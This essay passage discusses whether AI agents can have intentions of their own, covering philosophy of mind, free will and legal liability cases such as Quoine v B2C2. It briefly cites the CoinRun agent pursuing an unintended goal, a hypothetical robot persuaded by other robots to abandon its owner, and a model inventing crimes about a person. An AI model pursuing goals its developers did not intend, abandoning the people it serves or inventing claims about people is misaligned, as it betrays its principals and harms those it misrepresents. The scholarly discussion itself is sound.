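In 1843, the English mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, had no pretensions to originate anything and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. This describes the garden robot fairly well. Its programmers supplied its goal and all its plans, so the robot's intentions seem to be theirs, passed on to it.

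Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, answered Lovelace's objection by saying that machines often took him by surprise. He thought the objection was tempting because people assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. A programmer can know every rule in a program without foreseeing what the rules will do together. Turing also asked whether anyone can be certain that their own original work didn't grow from a seed their teachers planted.

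Surprise alone proves little, since dice rolls are surprising too. Turing's remarks about learning are more convincing. He proposed building a program that resembled a child's mind and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. He expected its teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it.

Modern training is much like this. Developers choose a network, some data and often a reward, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network's numbers. Nobody writes down the goal that results, and it can differ from the one the developers wanted, as the CoinRun agent's did. The developers still caused this goal, as a follower of Lovelace could point out, but parents also cause many of their children's ambitions without choosing them or even knowing about them.

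A goal doesn't become an agent's own just because its makers didn't want it. If a programmer types "potatoes" instead of "tomatoes" in a robot's instructions, the robot will pursue a goal nobody chose, but we would call this a bug, not the robot's idea. Training differs from a typing error because it tends to keep whatever has led to reward. Whether that difference could make a goal the agent's own depends on where the content of an intention comes from.

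### The room and the survival robot

A fridge note that reads "water the tomatoes" is about tomatoes only because people use those words that way. Philosophers call this derived intentionality, as opposed to the intrinsic intentionality that a person's thoughts seem to have. Searle argued in his 1980 paper "Minds, Brains, and Programs" that running a program can't give a computer the intrinsic kind.

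Searle imagines himself in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols, which he can't read, and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes in the rulebook and passes back symbols that Chinese speakers take for sensible answers, though he understands none of it. A computer running the rulebook as a program has nothing he lacks, so Searle concludes that following a program isn't enough for understanding.

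Some critics reply that the whole room understands Chinese, although the man doesn't. Searle answers that if he memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, the whole system would be inside him and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Others suggest putting the computer in a robot with cameras and arms. Searle answers that the cameras would only deliver more symbols. Neither answer is decisive, because the whole system may understand even if the man doesn't, just as Searle understands English although no single neuron in his head does.

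Dennett rejected the distinction between intrinsic and derived intentionality. One of his examples is a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. A quarter puts it into a state that means, roughly, "this is a quarter", and if a worthless metal disc does the same, the machine has made a mistake. Someone then ships the machine to Panama, where a local coin of the same size and metal triggers the same state. Once a drinks company there adopts the machine to detect the local coin, the state's meaning changes and accepting an American quarter becomes a mistake, although nothing inside the machine has changed.

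Searle could agree about drinks machines, so Dennett next imagines a more sophisticated machine. In his example, you want to live until 2401, and the only way is to hibernate in a capsule. You build a giant robot to carry the capsule and keep you alive. Since you will be unconscious, the robot has to find energy, avoid danger, make its own plans and perhaps form alliances with other robots on similar missions. It may spend a century on a foolish project, or another robot may persuade it to abandon you. If artefacts have only derived intentionality, this robot never really plans or decides anything.

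But on a view that Richard Dawkins made famous, people are also survival machines, which natural selection designed to preserve their genes. If being designed for a purpose makes the robot's intentionality derived, ours is derived as well. Dennett concludes that all intentionality is derived, not that people have no thoughts. He considered the biology uncontroversial, and in *Postscript, 1994* (Dennett, 1994) he recalls his surprise that philosophers dismissed the description of people as survival machines.

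Even if the biology is sound, the comparison may have a weak point. A note on a fridge gets its meaning from someone who has thoughts, but natural selection has none. A defender of intrinsic intentionality can therefore say that human thoughts don't derive their content from anything else. This is a good reply, but a defender who gives it concedes that a process without understanding can produce creatures whose states have content of their own. The defender then has a harder time explaining why training could never do the same.

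### Content from learning

According to a mainstream theory in the philosophy of biology, the heart's function is to pump blood because hearts persisted as a result of pumping blood. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) follows other philosophers in arguing that learning can also create functions, since it too preserves whatever has the right effects.

Butlin starts from a theory by Fred Dretske. Suppose a bird's visual system enters a certain state whenever the bird sees red pellets. The bird pecks at some, finds them tasty, and learns to peck whenever it is in that state. The state came to cause pecking partly because it correlated with red pellets. Dretske says it therefore represents red pellets, and no designer or interpreter had to give it that content.

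An image classifier that learns to label pandas also meets Dretske's conditions, but Butlin denies that it is an agent. Its labels have no effect on which picture it receives next, so it can't learn to do one thing for the sake of another. A reinforcement learner can. Suppose the garden robot has learned that watering with a full tank is worth 10. Filling the tank costs 1 and doesn't wet anything. A common learning method raises or lowers the stored value of an action in proportion to:

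*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

*R* is the immediate reward, *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the stored value of the action just taken, and *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the stored value of the best action in the next situation. The number γ makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9 and filling the tank starts with a value of 0, the result is −1 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 8. The value of filling the tank goes up even though its immediate reward was negative, and the robot comes to fill the tank because of what this makes possible. Butlin thinks this kind of learning gives a system goals. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* adds that when such a system also uses a model of its environment to search ahead, we can reasonably say that it acts for reasons.

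This is the best reply to the claim that all of a machine's content is borrowed, but it has odd consequences. Butlin accepts that if supervised learning produced a perfect imitation of the robot, by copying its action in each situation, the imitation would not be an agent. Only the original robot would have goals, even though the two could behave identically. An investigator who follows Davidson and looks for the present cause of an action may find no difference between them.

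The history of a state may also leave its content unclear. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that, on Dretske's theory, a learner can misrepresent something only after it has finished learning, and nothing marks when learning ends. AI systems often avoid this problem because developers stop training them on a definite day. The CoinRun agent raises a harder problem, because its history and its present behaviour support different answers about its goal. It was rewarded for reaching the coin, so we could say that its function is to get coins and that it malfunctions when it runs past one, but its present behaviour indicates that it was never after the coin.

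In 2022 Butlin argued that language models trained only to predict the next word of existing text are not agents, because their outputs during training don't affect their next inputs. But he thought a chatbot could take instrumental actions if it could predict how a user would respond and evaluate where the conversation was going. Developers now also train many language models by reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks, and his account gives much more reason to ascribe goals to these models.

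### Sampling and choosing

A state can have content without being a commitment of the agent's own. Keshet argues that language models have no such commitments, and his argument runs as follows:

1. Moral responsibility requires commitment-bearing agency.
2. Such agency requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to take one's actions as one's own.
3. Such agency constitutes the kind of free will that matters for responsibility.
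4. Transformer-based systems lack both requirements, and so lack that kind of free will.
5. They are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

For the first premise, Keshet contrasts someone who deliberately deceives another person with someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. Only the deceiver's act expresses a commitment that she can answer for. For the second, he describes a person who intends to keep a promise, understands it as binding on her, and can recognise that she has broken it. A thermometer that wrongly displays 22°C hasn't made a mistake in this sense, because the reading means nothing to it. The third premise treats free will as acting for reasons and owning one's actions, so a deterministic agent could have it. The conclusion about responsibility doesn't need this premise, which only connects the argument to free will.

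These three premises belong to a general theory of agency. Only the fourth concerns transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, and much of Keshet's support for it is general too. Searle's argument, if it works, applies to every program. Keshet also relies on Stevan Harnad's argument that symbols can't acquire meaning solely from other symbols, which applies to any system that learns only from text, whatever its architecture. Keshet extends it to models that process images and sound by pointing out that they often neglect these inputs in favour of text. But this finding is about how well present models work, and it might not hold for better ones.

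Part of the argument is specific to language models and concerns how they produce text. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampling procedure selects one. If the model gives "barrel" a probability of 0.7 and "tap" 0.3, ordinary sampling selects "tap" three times in ten. A lower "temperature" favours the more likely word, so at 0.5 the probability of "barrel" rises to 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 0.84. Greedy decoding always selects "barrel". In Keshet's view, the variation between runs isn't choice, because randomness makes the output less predictable without making it the system's own.

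He is right about the random draw. But if there is a choice, it may happen earlier, in the computation that produced the 0.7. With greedy decoding, there is no draw. A coin toss isn't a choice, but a woman who tosses a coin to decide between two equally attractive bookshops is still able to choose.

Keshet also says that sampling plays no part in training. This is true when a model is learning to predict existing text, but not in reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own outputs and training favours those that score well. Butlin gives InstructGPT, a fine-tuned version of GPT-3, as an early example.

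Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, and some methods generate several lines of reasoning and select one. For Keshet, this is still statistical selection, because the system picks an answer by its likelihood, its consistency with other answers or an outside score, and doesn't recognise anything as a reason. That is a fair description of a program that generates twenty answers and returns the most common, but it is less convincing for a model that finds an error in its own third step and abandons the approach. If Keshet replied that the correction is also just a sequence of likely tokens, no behaviour could count against his premise, and we could equally describe the traveller's change of plan as a sequence of firing neurons.

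He also claims that these systems have no point of view from which they could endorse or disavow an output. Lindsey's forced-word experiment is modest evidence against this, since Claude usually disowned the word it hadn't chosen. But the experiment doesn't show that Claude could take responsibility for a broken promise, which requires much more than disowning a word.

An appendix to Keshet's paper covers four objections. He replies to Dennett's followers that being able to predict a system by treating it as if it had beliefs doesn't make those beliefs meaningful to the system. This restates the disagreement more than it resolves it. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs wouldn't show that a system's states mean anything to it. But most functionalists also consider the roles of inner states,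 so this reply doesn't address their view.

Keshet agrees with compatibilists about determinism, but argues that language models don't evaluate reasons or recognise them as reasons. The last objection he considers is that models can produce sophisticated moral arguments. He answers that a model may say in one context that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, with no capacity to reconcile the two. People also contradict themselves, so the relevant test is whether the model revises its view when someone shows it both answers, and whether the revision lasts. A model that keeps no memory between conversations would fail the second part.

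### If the makers designed the whole agent

Even if a future AI agent met all of Keshet's conditions by understanding its intentions, endorsing them and answering for what it does, its makers might still have designed it to endorse exactly what they wanted. Philosophers have worked out this worry with human examples, and it is the hardest challenge to the idea that an agent with encoded goals could be free.

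The American philosopher Derk Pereboom describes four versions of Professor Plum, who kills Ms White for selfish reasons. In every version, Plum endorses the desire he acts on, could have responded to different reasons, and isn't driven by an irresistible urge. He meets the conditions compatibilists usually set.

1. Neuroscientists control Plum's reasoning from moment to moment by radio.
2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly.
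3. His family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist.
4. He is an ordinary man in a deterministic world, and the past and the laws of nature led him to reason this way.

Most people agree that Plum isn't responsible in the first case. Pereboom argues that no difference between one case and the next could make Plum responsible, so he isn't responsible in the fourth case either. Pereboom's reason is that factors beyond Plum's control determine what he does in all four cases.

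In Mele's version, the designer acts only once. In a deterministic world, a goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She works out which arrangement of atoms will lead to it and creates a zygote with that arrangement in a woman's body. The zygote grows into Ernie, a thoughtful and self-controlled man who eventually deliberates and does what Diana planned. If Ernie isn't free, and his zygote doesn't differ in any relevant way from an ordinary one in a deterministic world, then nobody in such a world is free. Mele presents this argument without accepting its conclusion, and remains undecided about compatibilism.

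Some compatibilists, including Michael McKenna, reply that it isn't obvious that the ordinary Plum is blameless. If the four cases don't differ in any way that matters, they argue, we should become less confident that the Plum in the first case is blameless. Frankfurt likewise thought that people can be responsible for acting on desires that someone else implanted, provided that they identify with those desires. This view is consistent, but it means accepting that the manipulated Plum is to blame for a murder the neuroscientists arranged.

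Other compatibilists look for a difference between the cases. When the neuroscientists steer every step, the reasoning is arguably theirs and not Plum's. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza require that a person has taken responsibility for the process that produces his actions, which manipulation can prevent. Ernie is harder to exclude on these grounds, because Diana acts before he has any values to override, and he then grows up normally. Fischer replies by imagining that the same zygote forms without a goddess and leads to the same life. It is hard to see why Diana's plans should make Ernie less free than this other man. Incompatibilists can agree that the two men are alike and conclude that neither is free.

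None of these arguments applies only to machines. Someone who thinks that design rules out freedom for an AI agent, but that people are free even if determinism is true, has to explain why design is worse for freedom than other causes. The most promising difference is that developers may keep control of an agent after they make it. Developers who rewrite an agent's goals whenever they dislike its choices are more like the neuroscientists with the radio than the parents of a grown child.

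### Whose state of mind does a court examine?

When a program acts without anyone watching, a court may have to decide whose knowledge and purposes count. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerned 13 trades that computers made on 19 April 2017. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency trading platform, where B2C2 traded with a program that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed. In case the program found too few prices on the platform to work, Boonen had given it a fallback price for selling ether of 10 bitcoins each, about 250 times the market price.

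Quoine then changed some passwords and forgot to update its own trading program, which lost access to outside prices. With few orders left on the platform, the software calculated that two customers might be unable to repay the ether they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's. They paid about 3,092 bitcoins for 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoins at the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

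Quoine argued that the customers had made a mistake about the price and that B2C2 knew or should have known this. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. The majority reasoned that both programs were deterministic, meaning they always gave the same output for the same input and could do only what their programmers had set them to do. The court should therefore examine what the programmer knew, from when he wrote the program until it made the contract. The majority asked whether Boonen had set the price knowing that only someone acting by mistake would accept it, and in order to take advantage of that mistake. The trial judge had found that Boonen mainly wanted to protect B2C2 against unexpected events, and the majority agreed. They also held that the customers had been mistaken about how the platform would behave, not about the terms of the trades. B2C2 won its claim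 for breach of contract.

Jonathan Mance dissented, arguing that Boonen could not have foreseen these particular trades, so examining his thoughts when he wrote the program leaves out the circumstances that would normally matter most. Mance preferred to ask what a trader would have thought on learning what had happened. B2C2 had reacted the next morning by emailing Quoine about a "major" database breakdown. Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and he would have let Quoine undo the trades.

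The majority's approach is close to Lovelace's view because it treats any purpose the program had as the programmer's. This suits Boonen's software but would work badly for a trained network. Like that software, a trained network can give the same output whenever it receives the same input, but no programmer chose that output or could explain it. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". Mance's question would still have an answer in such a case, because it doesn't require anyone to have had the relevant thought beforehand.

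Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, also want to avoid searching for a machine's state of mind. They hold that current AI programs don't have intentions in the way that people do, and worry that companies could escape liability by using programs wherever the law requires an intention. They recommend two methods that courts already use: presuming that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and holding the people who design and use it to an objective standard, usually reasonable care. If a human doing the same job would owe a client the highest standard of care, they think a company that uses a program instead should owe the same.

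Suppose someone asks a language model to list a man's crimes, and it invents several. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Ayres and Balkin think this test makes no sense for the model. They would treat it as a possibly defective product and ask whether its designers took reasonable care over training data, filters, testing and warnings. A person who published the list would fall under ordinary defamation law, with some adjustments, because she, unlike the model, has intentions. Liability usually depends on what a speaker actually knew because a stricter rule would frighten people out of saying valuable things. That reason doesn't apply to a program, which has no such fear and no liberty to protect.

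Most of this would be sensible even if AI agents did have intentions, since their makers would still be responsible for taking care. The presumption about foreseeable consequences is more doubtful, because it removes the difference between an aim and a side effect, on which competition law often depends. Suppose a pricing program cuts prices to attract customers, and a rival foreseeably goes out of business. Under the presumption, the program intended to ruin the rival, just as if it had deliberately lost money to do so.

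In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) would let courts treat some of what AI agents do as intentional. They draw on experiments in which agents persisted in goals and formed strategies, and develop factors for deciding when to treat an agent's action as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They argue that the law can take an agent's conduct seriously without making the agent a legal person.
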